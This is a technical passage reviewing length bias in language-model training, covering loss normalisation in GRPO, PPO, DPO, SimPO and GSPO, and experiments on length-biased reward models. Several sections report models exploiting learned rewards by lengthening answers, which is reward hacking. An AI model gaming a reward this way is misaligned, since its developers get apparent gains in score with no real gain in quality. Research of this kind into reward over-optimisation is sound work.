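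$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})A_i\big)$$

The paper gives two reasons against dividing by each response's length. It makes good long reasoning harder to learn from, because each token has little weight. It also does too little to discourage gibberish and repetition, which are common in very long responses. With token-level averaging, a pattern is encouraged or discouraged equally, regardless of the length of the response it appears in.

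All the responses in a group now share one divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in the undivided gradient. If the total number of tokens is roughly constant, the update is close to the undivided gradient divided by $L$, and its drifts are close to those in the table's undivided column. But if the code averages each group separately, a group with long responses gets a larger divisor, so prompts that produce long answers count for less.

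Huang and colleagues object that this averaging makes the balance between correct and wrong answers depend on their lengths. For 0/1 rewards, a group of $G$ responses with $k$ correct ones gives

$$J_{\mathrm{token}}\propto\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\big(\bar T_+\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\bar\delta_-\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms without the advantage. They call this *sign–length coupling*. For example, if one correct answer has 200 tokens and three wrong ones have 600 each, the positive weights add up to 346 and the negative ones to −1,039 (own calculation). Averaging within each response first gives +1.73 and −1.73.

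Liu and colleagues call essentially the same weighting unbiased because the two papers measure bias against different standards. On average, an excess of negative tokens does not distort the gradient of expected reward, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero when responses are sampled from the current policy. But an update uses a small group of responses, often reuses it and clips some of its terms, so the cancellation is incomplete and a large imbalance could make training less stable.

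*Balanced Aggregation* averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. Every token within a set has the same weight, so correct answers don't tend to get shorter and wrong ones don't tend to get longer (own derivation). In the case with wrong answers of 100 or 1,000 tokens, the drift is −0.08 instead of +0.36, which matches the drift without division when rounded to two decimals.

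There is still a good reason to give long responses less weight. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the noise in a response's gradient grows with its length, since every token adds some. In 128 answers to a mathematics question sampled from Qwen2.5-7B, the squared deviation from the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to length. The paper shows that, if this proportionality holds, dividing by each response's length gives the least noise relative to the size of the update. By that measure, token-level averaging is about 15% noisier than dividing by each response's length for two answers of 100 and 300 tokens, and about five times as noisy for answers of 100 and 10,000 tokens (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

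Their own method gives response $i$ the weight

$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{|y_i|^{-\eta}}{\sum_j |y_j|^{-\eta}}$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\eta=0$ the weights are equal, as in Dr. GRPO, and at $\eta=1$ the noise is lowest. He and colleagues call the method unbiased because the weights always add up to $1/M$. The proof treats the lengths as fixed and assumes that each response's gradient has the same average whatever its length. That assumption fails for the stop decision, since a short response contains a stop where a longer one continued. At $\eta=1$ the relative weights within a group are the same as GRPO's, so correct answers still tend to get shorter and wrong ones longer (own observation).

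### Whether a smaller loss favours a response

Fatemi and colleagues agree that negative advantages lengthen answers but reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that a longer response also has more terms in its sum, so the numerator of the average grows along with the denominator. They offer three theorems as an alternative explanation.

The first concerns PPO with an average over tokens. PPO's advantage estimate has a setting $\lambda$, usually 0.95, which makes the credit for a later surprise fade by 5% per token. Let $\delta$ be the final reward minus the value network's last prediction, and $T$ the length of the response. If the network's predictions change little from one token to the next, the average loss is approximately proportional to

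$$-\frac{\delta}{T(1-\lambda)}\ \text{ for }\lambda<1,\qquad\qquad -\delta\ \text{ for }\lambda=1$$

plus an error term, which stays bounded for $\lambda<1$ but grows with $T$ for $\lambda=1$. When $\delta$ is negative and $\lambda<1$, a longer response has a smaller loss, and Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours it. When $\delta$ is positive, a shorter response has the smaller loss.

The factor $1/T$ in this result comes from averaging the loss over tokens. If the loss is summed instead, as in the original PPO objective, the length disappears from the main term for long responses (own observation). The theorem therefore relies on the same division by length that Liu and colleagues criticise.

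The step from "smaller loss" to "favoured" is also unsafe. An optimiser cannot replace a sampled response with a longer one. It can only change the probabilities of tokens, so the gradient determines what happens, and the two criteria can disagree (own analysis):

- Right after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, and a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 has a GRPO loss of 0.58 at any length. Comparing losses suggests no preference about length, but the gradient makes wrong answers longer.
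- Without the division, the loss is 0.58 times the number of tokens. Comparing losses suggests that wrong answers should get shorter, but the gradient leaves the distribution of their lengths unchanged in the idealised calculation.

A response has only one EOS token however long it is, so dividing the loss by length gives that token less weight in the gradient as the response gets longer. The objection that the numerator and denominator grow together is correct for the value of the loss, but it does not change this effect on the gradient.

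Under the second theorem, lowering the probability of the EOS token reduces the loss when a GRPO response has a negative advantage, and raising it reduces the loss when the advantage is positive. The same is true of every other token in the response. Suppose half the answers to a prompt stop at 100 tokens, half continue to 300, and all have an advantage of −0.58. Training on the short answers lowers the probability of stopping at token 100, while training on the long ones raises it by making continuation less likely. Without division by length, these effects cancel on average. With it, the per-token weights are −0.0058 for the short answers and −0.0019 for the long ones, so the stop probability falls (own calculation). The theorem therefore implies longer answers only when combined with division by length, the explanation it was meant to replace.

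The third theorem compares two correct answers that have the same advantage and differ from the first token. The shorter one gets the larger gradient at that token if

$$\rho_S f_S>\frac{T_S}{T_L}\,\tilde\kappa\,\rho_L f_L$$

where $S$ and $L$ mark the short and long answers, $\rho$ is the probability ratio, $f$ depends on the token probabilities, and $\tilde\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the network. If everything else is equal and $\tilde\kappa$ is close to 1, the shorter answer wins because $T_S/T_L$ is below 1. That ratio comes directly from the two factors of $1/|y|$, so this theorem supports the argument by Liu and colleagues.

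PPO can also favor longer answers without dividing by length. Suppose every answer to a hard problem earns −0.5, but the value network predicts −0.4 throughout. Stopping now has an advantage of −0.1. With $\lambda=0.95$, writing another 100 tokens before stopping has an advantage of only $-0.1\times0.95^{100}$, or about −0.0006, because $\lambda$ discounts the value network's error for each token before the end. The reward is the same either way, but continuing has the higher advantage, so the probability of stopping falls (own calculation). This effect requires the value network to overestimate, which Fatemi and colleagues separately argue tends to happen when rewards are negative.

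To support the first theorem, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew, which they take as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But if the code divides a positive loss by the number of tokens, longer answers will lower the loss whatever made them longer. The result is compatible with their explanation, but also with bias from the division or with a value network that overestimates returns.

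### Dividing log-probabilities in preference losses

DPO scores a response by $\beta$ times its summed log-ratio. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token. As Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, write it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-m\right)$$

where $m$ is a margin by which the winner should lead. Without a reference policy, some normalization is useful, because every token's log-probability is negative or zero and a plain sum favours short responses. DPO's log-ratios can be positive or negative, so its sum has no such built-in preference.

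Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and divides each log-ratio by the response's length. To find the policy it aims at, suppose that training fits the preferences exactly (this derivation and the following examples are the report's own). Differences between scores then equal differences between rewards, so

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-c(x)$$

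and therefore

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward rises by 3, so does $c$, and the policy stays the same. This division therefore avoids the problem with $r/|y|$, where the policy depends on the arbitrary choice of which reward counts as zero. If all responses have the same reward, $c$ equals that reward and the policy is the reference policy.

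Ordinary DPO gives two responses with equal rewards the same log-ratio. Length-normalised DPO gives them the same log-ratio per token, so their total log-ratios scale with length. Suppose the reference policy gives four responses a probability of 25% each. Two are good, with a reward of 1, and two are bad, with a reward of 0.

| Response | DPO, β = 1 | Length-normalised DPO, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
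| Good, 100 tokens | 36.6% | 32.2% |
| Good, 300 tokens | 36.6% | 53.3% |
| Bad, 100 tokens | 13.4% | 11.8% |
| Bad, 300 tokens | 13.4% | 2.7% |

(The two values of $\beta$ differ because one multiplies a sum and the other an average.) The reward has no length bias, and DPO leaves the mean length at 200 tokens. The normalised loss raises it to 212, because it increases the probability of the long good answer more than that of the short one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the long good answer's share rises to 66% and the mean length to 231. Among bad answers, the long one loses more probability than the short one.

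With a length-biased reward, the normalised loss can do better or worse than DPO. Suppose lengths of 100 and 300 tokens are equally likely, and the reward is 0.001 per token. DPO with $\beta=1$ raises the share of long answers to 55%, and the normalised loss with $\beta=200$ raises it to just under 54%. But the normalised loss also introduces the term $a|y|^2/\beta$ in the exponent. In the geometric example, the reference probabilities fall only exponentially with length, so the quadratic term eventually outgrows this decay for any $c$. Length-normalised DPO then has no optimum at any $\beta$, whereas DPO has one whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 0.04. Actual preference data cover a limited range of lengths, and training stops well before an exact fit, so this result describes the direction in which the loss pushes, not what a trained model will do.

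Ignoring its margin, SimPO gives the same kind of formula without $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Two equally good answers then have the same average log-probability per token. If that average is −0.1, a particular 300-token answer is $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times less likely than a particular 100-token answer. This need not make answers short overall, because there are many more possible long answers than short ones.

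Gupta and colleagues predict a different side effect, that models will learn to cut rejected responses short. They conjecture that for some coherent responses, the average uncertainty per token falls as the response gets longer. They found this trend in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A shorter response would then have a lower average log-probability. Training is meant to lower this average for rejected responses, so they argue that the model can reduce the loss by ending those responses early instead of learning what makes them bad.

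The trend is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Rejected responses in a dataset are fixed texts, and the loss contains no shortened versions of them whose probability training could raise instead. The loss directly lowers the probabilities of a rejected response's tokens, and if these include the EOS token, the model becomes less likely to stop there. The argument relies on comparing the scores of different texts, much as Fatemi and colleagues compare the losses of different responses. Truncation could still arise indirectly through shared parameters, or when developers repeatedly collect new pairs from the model, but the conjecture does not establish either route.

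As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty on early stopping:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{EOS}}\,P(\mathrm{EOS}\text{ at }|y|)\,\max(0,\ \text{target}-|y|)$$

Here $\lambda_{\mathrm{EOS}}$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. With a target of 300 tokens, the penalty for a 100-token response is 200 times its stop probability times $\lambda_{\mathrm{EOS}}$. The sum covers both preferred and rejected responses, so the penalty also lowers the stop probability at the end of good short answers and could lengthen them without improving their quality.

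### Dividing the exponent of a probability ratio

Generating responses is expensive, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. An exact correction would weight each response by

$$W=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated it. A product of thousands of ratios is very noisy. GRPO uses each token's own ratio instead, which is less noisy but biased. Group sequence policy optimization, or GSPO, uses $W^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this reduces the noise but is no longer the exact correction. It proposes a cumulative ratio for each token, which it describes as unbiased and less noisy than $W$.

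The exponent weakens the correction most for long answers. If every token has become 0.1% more likely, $W$ is 1.11 for a response of 100 tokens and about 20 for one of 3,000 tokens, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001 (own calculation). *VESPO* (2026) identifies this as a length-dependent bias. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, restate it in terms of the distribution that the weighted responses represent. For responses of length $T$, that distribution is proportional to

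$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)^{1-1/T}\,\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}$$

For a one-token answer, this expression equals the current policy. At 1,000 tokens, the current policy's exponent is 0.001, so the update treats long answers almost as if the old policy were still in use.

The weaker correction does not consistently favor long or short answers. GSPO gives long answers in the old batch too much weight if recent updates have made them less likely, and too little if updates have made them more likely. Whether this raises or lowers the stop probability depends on the advantages of those answers (own observation). *VESPO* and Chen and colleagues each avoid the exponent by applying a function of $W$ that suppresses extreme values and does not change with length.

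GSPO also has a length effect that appears even when the batch is fresh. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, differentiate its objective. Ignoring clipping, response $i$ contributes

$$W_i^{1/|y_i|}\,A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Differentiating the geometric mean produces another factor of $1/|y_i|$. On the first update, all ratios are 1 and the gradient equals GRPO's, so the same drifts apply (own observation). The proposed repair, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by $|y_i|$, which cancels the factor in front of the sum but keeps the exponent on $W_i$.

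After the first update, clipping can turn this factor into pressure towards shorter answers. GSPO clips whole responses, and developers often set a wider limit for increases in the ratio than for decreases. Clipping removes correct answers from the update when their ratio rises too far and wrong answers when their ratio falls too far, so the tighter limit on decreases means that more wrong answers are removed. Liu, Yin and colleagues use this to explain why responses got shorter in their GSPO training runs. The drift calculation supports their explanation. With lengths of 100 and 300 tokens, 25% accuracy and a reward independent of length, correct and wrong answers together produce no drift. If clipping removes all the wrong answers and the advantages stay the same, the drift is −0.06, because nothing offsets the push towards short correct answers (own calculation).

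## Experiments with learned rewards

In theory, a reward that rises only slightly with length can make answers much longer, and a KL penalty does little to prevent it. When answers get longer in practice, the cause could be the reward or the form of the training objective. The most informative experiments hold the algorithm fixed and change the reward, or hold the preference data fixed and change the loss.

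### How reward models score length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT records people's choices between long answers to open questions. The preferences in Stack come from upvotes on technical answers at StackExchange. RLCD contains conversations with two replies by a language model, one written after a prompt for a helpful answer and the other after a prompt for an unhelpful one.

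| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same with length-balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same with length-balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not arise because some prompts need longer answers than others. In the WebGPT data, people preferred longer answers only weakly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy examples caused this. The reward model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. *Loose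 lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and reward when a reward model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues scored 4,000 outputs.

Whether a KL-regularised optimum exists at a low $\beta$ depends on whether the bias keeps growing with length or levels off, which a correlation does not show. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a small network to the relation between length and reward, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Reward rose almost linearly with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases declined slightly for the longest. With a reward of this shape, answers should grow for a while and then stop. However, the reward models were trained on HH dialogues, in which the average response is just under 80 tokens according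 to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). The flattening is therefore weak evidence about responses of several thousand tokens.

### PPO with a length-biased reward

When Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B models with PPO against their reward models, average answers grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. The shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD, and the rest came from higher rewards within bins. Stack's starting answers were already near the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

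The 98% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A run with a larger KL weight, whose answers stayed closer to the original length, still gave 85%. Even a high share does not prove exploitation, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

They then used a reward based only on length, $1-\big||y|/L-1\big|$, which is highest at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models simulating a panel of human judges compared each model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives mean lengths in tokens, with win rates in brackets.

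| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 (58%) | 257 (58%) | 94 (63%) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 (56%) | 252 (59%) | 98 (64%) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 (53%) | 248 (58%) | 163 (51%) |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 141 (48%) | 249 (57%) | 117 (52%) |

A reward based only on length produced almost the same win rates as the learned rewards, so a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has taught the policy anything beyond length. The judges' preference for longer answers cannot fully explain this result, because on WebGPT the model trained with the length-only reward won more often than the longest of eight samples, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so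 it had to add descriptive text instead.

The length-only runs also show how the KL penalty affects length when the reward is known. The penalty held answers to 118 tokens on WebGPT, compared with 167 without it, and to 98 on RLCD, compared with 163. Without the penalty, the RLCD run far exceeded its 120-token target, so PPO had not found the best policy even for this simple reward.

Tripling the KL weight $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the increase over the starting length from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and on RLCD the increase rose from 35 to 38. The judges preferred the resulting answers to standard PPO's in only 43% to 45% of comparisons. The share of the reward gain that did not come from length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD. This roughly fits the theory, in which a larger $\beta$ does not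 change how much length counts relative to quality. Weights above 0.12 hampered training.

Three other changes to PPO gave similar results:

- Standardising the rewards shortened answers to 128, 249 and 82 tokens on the three datasets. The win rate against standard PPO was 49% on WebGPT but only 46% and 41% on the others.
- Replacing overlong samples with other samples from the batch cut WebGPT answers to 127 tokens. On Stack and RLCD, the reward failed to improve during training.
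- An additive length penalty worked only on RLCD. Answers averaged 72 tokens there, and the win rate against standard PPO was 44%.

In every run that trained successfully, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

### Changing only the preference data

In the clearest test of the reward's role, Singhal and colleagues removed examples from the preference data until, for any given difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. They then trained a new reward model on the balanced data and ran PPO as before.

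On Stack, balancing reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. The policy still controlled when answers ended, and the objective was the same, so most of the growth under the original reward must have come from the reward. Balancing had much less effect on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62 and answers shortened only from 94 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance.

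Other changes to the data show that the correlation alone does not predict length. One method added pairs in which a response written for the prompt was preferred to one written for a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets. WebGPT answers shortened from 230 tokens to 139, but Stack answers stayed the same length and RLCD answers grew from 94 tokens to 112.

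### Length growth under DPO

Park and colleagues found that DPO also lengthens answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). Preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries). The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

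The theory predicts roughly this much growth from such a small difference in length. If the preference for length is weak and linear, and lengths are normally distributed, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses is $a\sigma^2$, where $a$ is the bias per token. The KL-regularised optimum shifts the mean length by $a\sigma^2/\beta$, so the predicted growth is the gap in the data divided by $\beta$ (own derivation). With $\beta=0.1$, this is 39 extra tokens in the dialogues (about 50%) and 27 in the summaries (about 74%). With $\beta=0.05$, the increases are twice as large. If dialogue lengths followed a geometric distribution instead, the mean would rise from 78 tokens to about 156 at $\beta=0.1$. These estimates assume that training fits the preferences exactly, and under that assumption length can double without a flaw in the loss.

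Park and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the model exploits errors in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers that the trained model wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward becomes length-biased outside the data it was trained on.

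That correlation could also appear without pressure towards longer answers. Suppose training changes the model's wording by 0.05 nats per token and leaves every stop probability unchanged. Answers do not get longer, but the average log-ratio of the model's own answers is 5 for a 100-token answer and 15 for a 300-token one (own calculation). The measurements are compatible with this explanation, because models trained with a length penalty showed the same correlation although their answers were only mildly longer than the starting model's. The growth in length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the correlation.

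In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of measurement across model sizes and values of $\beta$. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratios in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in every model when the divergence was small. They hypothesize that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference.

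This fits the earlier calculation that changing length adds little KL divergence. But at the exact optimum, the relative weight of length and quality is the same for every $\beta$, so the pattern would have to come from how models learn or from the accumulation of log-ratios just described. The study also shows that models can exploit features other than length. With a length penalty, the 2.8B model's win rate still rose and then fell, and at small divergences it did worse than without the penalty.

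### Searching harder for a high return

Length can also grow without further training. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling just one, and using more beams makes the search more thorough without changing the model. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the most probable text under a DPO-trained model is equivalent to searching for the highest return under its implicit reward, provided the return includes the reference model's log-probabilities.

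Researchers used 256 held-out summarisation prompts to test Pythia 2.8B models trained with three values of $\beta$. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15% compared with one beam. With more than five beams, summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer text. They interpret this as over-optimisation of a learned reward.

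A plain sum of log-probabilities favours short texts, so a more thorough search would normally shorten the output. Many beam search programs counter this by dividing the score by the number of tokens. If the program in this experiment did so, the division may have favoured long summaries more than the learned reward did (own observation). The experiment shows that a more thorough search can lengthen answers, but it is weaker evidence that the learned reward is the reason.

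### Keeping the data and changing the loss

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO's loss favours length regardless of the data. The loss sums one log-ratio per token, so they conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of a preferred response when it is long and underestimates it when it is short. Their alternative, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses and sums only their log-ratios. For a pair with 100 and 300 tokens, it uses all of the short response and a third of the long one. The long response's EOS token therefore enters the loss only a third of the time, which weakens training on the decision to stop there.

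To test the argument, they took two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. In one, the preferred response was always the longer of the two, and in the other it was always the shorter. They trained Tulu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
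| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The subsets alone cannot separate the two causes, because the preferred response in the second subset is always the shorter one, and any method that fits the data should learn to favor short responses. Comparing the columns is more useful because only the loss differs, and it shows that summing all the log-ratios can seriously reduce accuracy when the preferred responses are short. However, 5.6 of the 9.1 points that SamPO recovered came from a single test of instruction following (own calculation), and accuracy does not directly measure length.

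Tulu 2's answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training and 372 after DPO on the full dataset. Lu and colleagues also trained a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length and multiplies it by the average length of the pair. When both responses are equally long, this is the same as ordinary DPO. This version's answers averaged 283 tokens, an increase of 21 instead of 110. Both versions used the same data, the same starting model and a reference policy, which makes this the best evidence that the form of the loss affects length.

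It does not show that the loss would lengthen answers without a bias in the data, because the preferred response in UltraFeedback is usually the longer one and both losses learn from that bias. The effect also depends on the starting model. Ordinary DPO on the same data barely changed the length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, from 421 tokens to 422. Lu and colleagues attribute this stability to the model's extensive earlier training, including preference optimisation. That training may have taught the model clear stopping points, or it may already have lengthened the answers as far as the data would.

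### Repairs to the preference loss

Park and colleagues add a length penalty $\alpha|y|$ to the objective from which DPO is derived. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

If the preferred response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73 (own calculation).

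At the same $\beta$, the length penalty shortened answers considerably without a significant change in win rate. Among runs with answers of equal length, those with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries than those with $\beta=0.5$ and no length penalty. They also moved further from the reference policy. Penalising length directly therefore allowed more improvement in other respects than limiting length with a strong KL penalty.

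On the dialogues with $\beta=0.1$, DPO without the penalty nearly doubled the length of answers in the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Lu and colleagues compared several fixes in their own code. The table gives mean length in tokens, with the win rate in brackets. For the first two models, the win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and is length-controlled, meaning it is adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. For Pythia, it is the raw win rate against the starting model on the HH dialogues.

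| Loss | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 262 (10.0%) | 421 (22.9%) | – |
| DPO | 372 (15.0%) | 422 (23.2%) | 250 (74.5%) |
| DPO with additive penalty | 250 (13.4%) | 377 (27.4%) | 246 (69.0%) |
| Length-normalised DPO | 283 (14.5%) | – | – |
| SimPO | 336 (7.8%) | 375 (31.3%) | 15 (78.9%) |
| SamPO | 339 (17.6%) | 375 (32.0%) | 113 (82.8%) |

No repair had the same effect everywhere. The additive penalty removed all the growth in Tulu 2's response length but hardly changed the length of Pythia's dialogue answers. SamPO cut the length of Pythia's dialogue answers by more than half but lengthened the Reddit summaries from 54 tokens with DPO to 70.

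SimPO, which uses the average log-probability and has no reference policy, was the least predictable. Tulu 2 still wrote much longer answers than before training, while Pythia's dialogue answers shrank to 15 tokens, with replies such as "Sure!" in place of an offer to send links. GPT-4 still preferred Pythia's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the high win rate did not reveal that they were too short. On the summaries, SimPO won only 33% of the time. Tulu 2's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 40.6% before training to 29.6% after SimPO.

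SimPO did better in results that Gupta and colleagues collected from earlier papers. Across two Mistral and two Llama 3 models, its length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's. The additive penalty's results ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above. Lu and colleagues kept most training settings the same for all methods, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Since SimPO also drops the reference policy, neither set of results isolates the effect of length normalization.

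Gupta and colleagues proposed REFA's penalty on early stopping because they expected length normalization to teach models to cut rejected answers short. The version of REFA without extra weighting by reward beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 5.0 points on the same four models. But REFA also trains on sets of several responses instead of pairs, so the stop penalty may not be the cause of the gain. In a more informative test that varied only the penalty's strength, stronger penalties made Mistral-7B's answers steadily longer, and a moderate strength gave the best win rates. This confirms that training on the stop probability changes length, but it doesn't show that truncation had been the problem.

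Repeated rounds of REFA also appear to have produced some length exploitation. In each round, the current model wrote new responses and a reward model scored them. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the raw win rate exceeded the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 points after the first round, 3.0 after the second and 8.1 after the third (own calculation). Both rates improved, but the widening gap suggests that a growing part of the raw win rate came from the judge's preference for length.

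Two further penalties in the same work control length more directly. The first raises the stop probability at the points where the training responses end, and increasing its weight shortened answers. The second penalises stop probability before a token budget $b$ and rewards it afterwards. With a budget of 256 tokens, strengthening this penalty moved average length towards the budget, but enforcing the budget too strictly lowered the length-controlled win rate. These penalties let a developer control length through the stop probability, but they do not remove any length bias in the reward.

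### Repairs to the reward, and where the pressure goes

A debiased reward model addresses the cause that the Stack experiment identified. Zhao and colleagues train two networks, switching between them every eight steps. One predicts the reward from length alone, while the reward model learns to predict preferences and keep its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Because the length predictor can fit a curve, the method can remove a bias that levels off as responses get longer, which a constant penalty per token cannot do.

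In Zhao and colleagues' test data, the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of pairs. Debiasing lowered the reward model's accuracy on those pairs and raised it on the others, as one would expect if the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. Overall accuracy fell slightly. They also report that debiasing led to shorter answers and better length-controlled win rates with best-of-8 sampling and with DPO. They did not run PPO, so they did not test whether a policy that keeps sampling and updating would exploit any remaining bias.

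A correction can also appear to remove length bias while leaving it in place or reversing it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published method that smooths out the relation between length and reward, using five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now had a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all five had positive correlations within prompts. These within-prompt correlations matter because training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. With best-of-$n$ sampling, some length-controlled win rates improved and others fell, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in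 one case.

Another correction, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.369 to 0.441 in one test. The reward models had already been trained to have no length bias, and the paper describes the increase as partly undoing an overcorrection. Lowering the correlation is therefore not always an improvement, since the reward may already penalise length too much.

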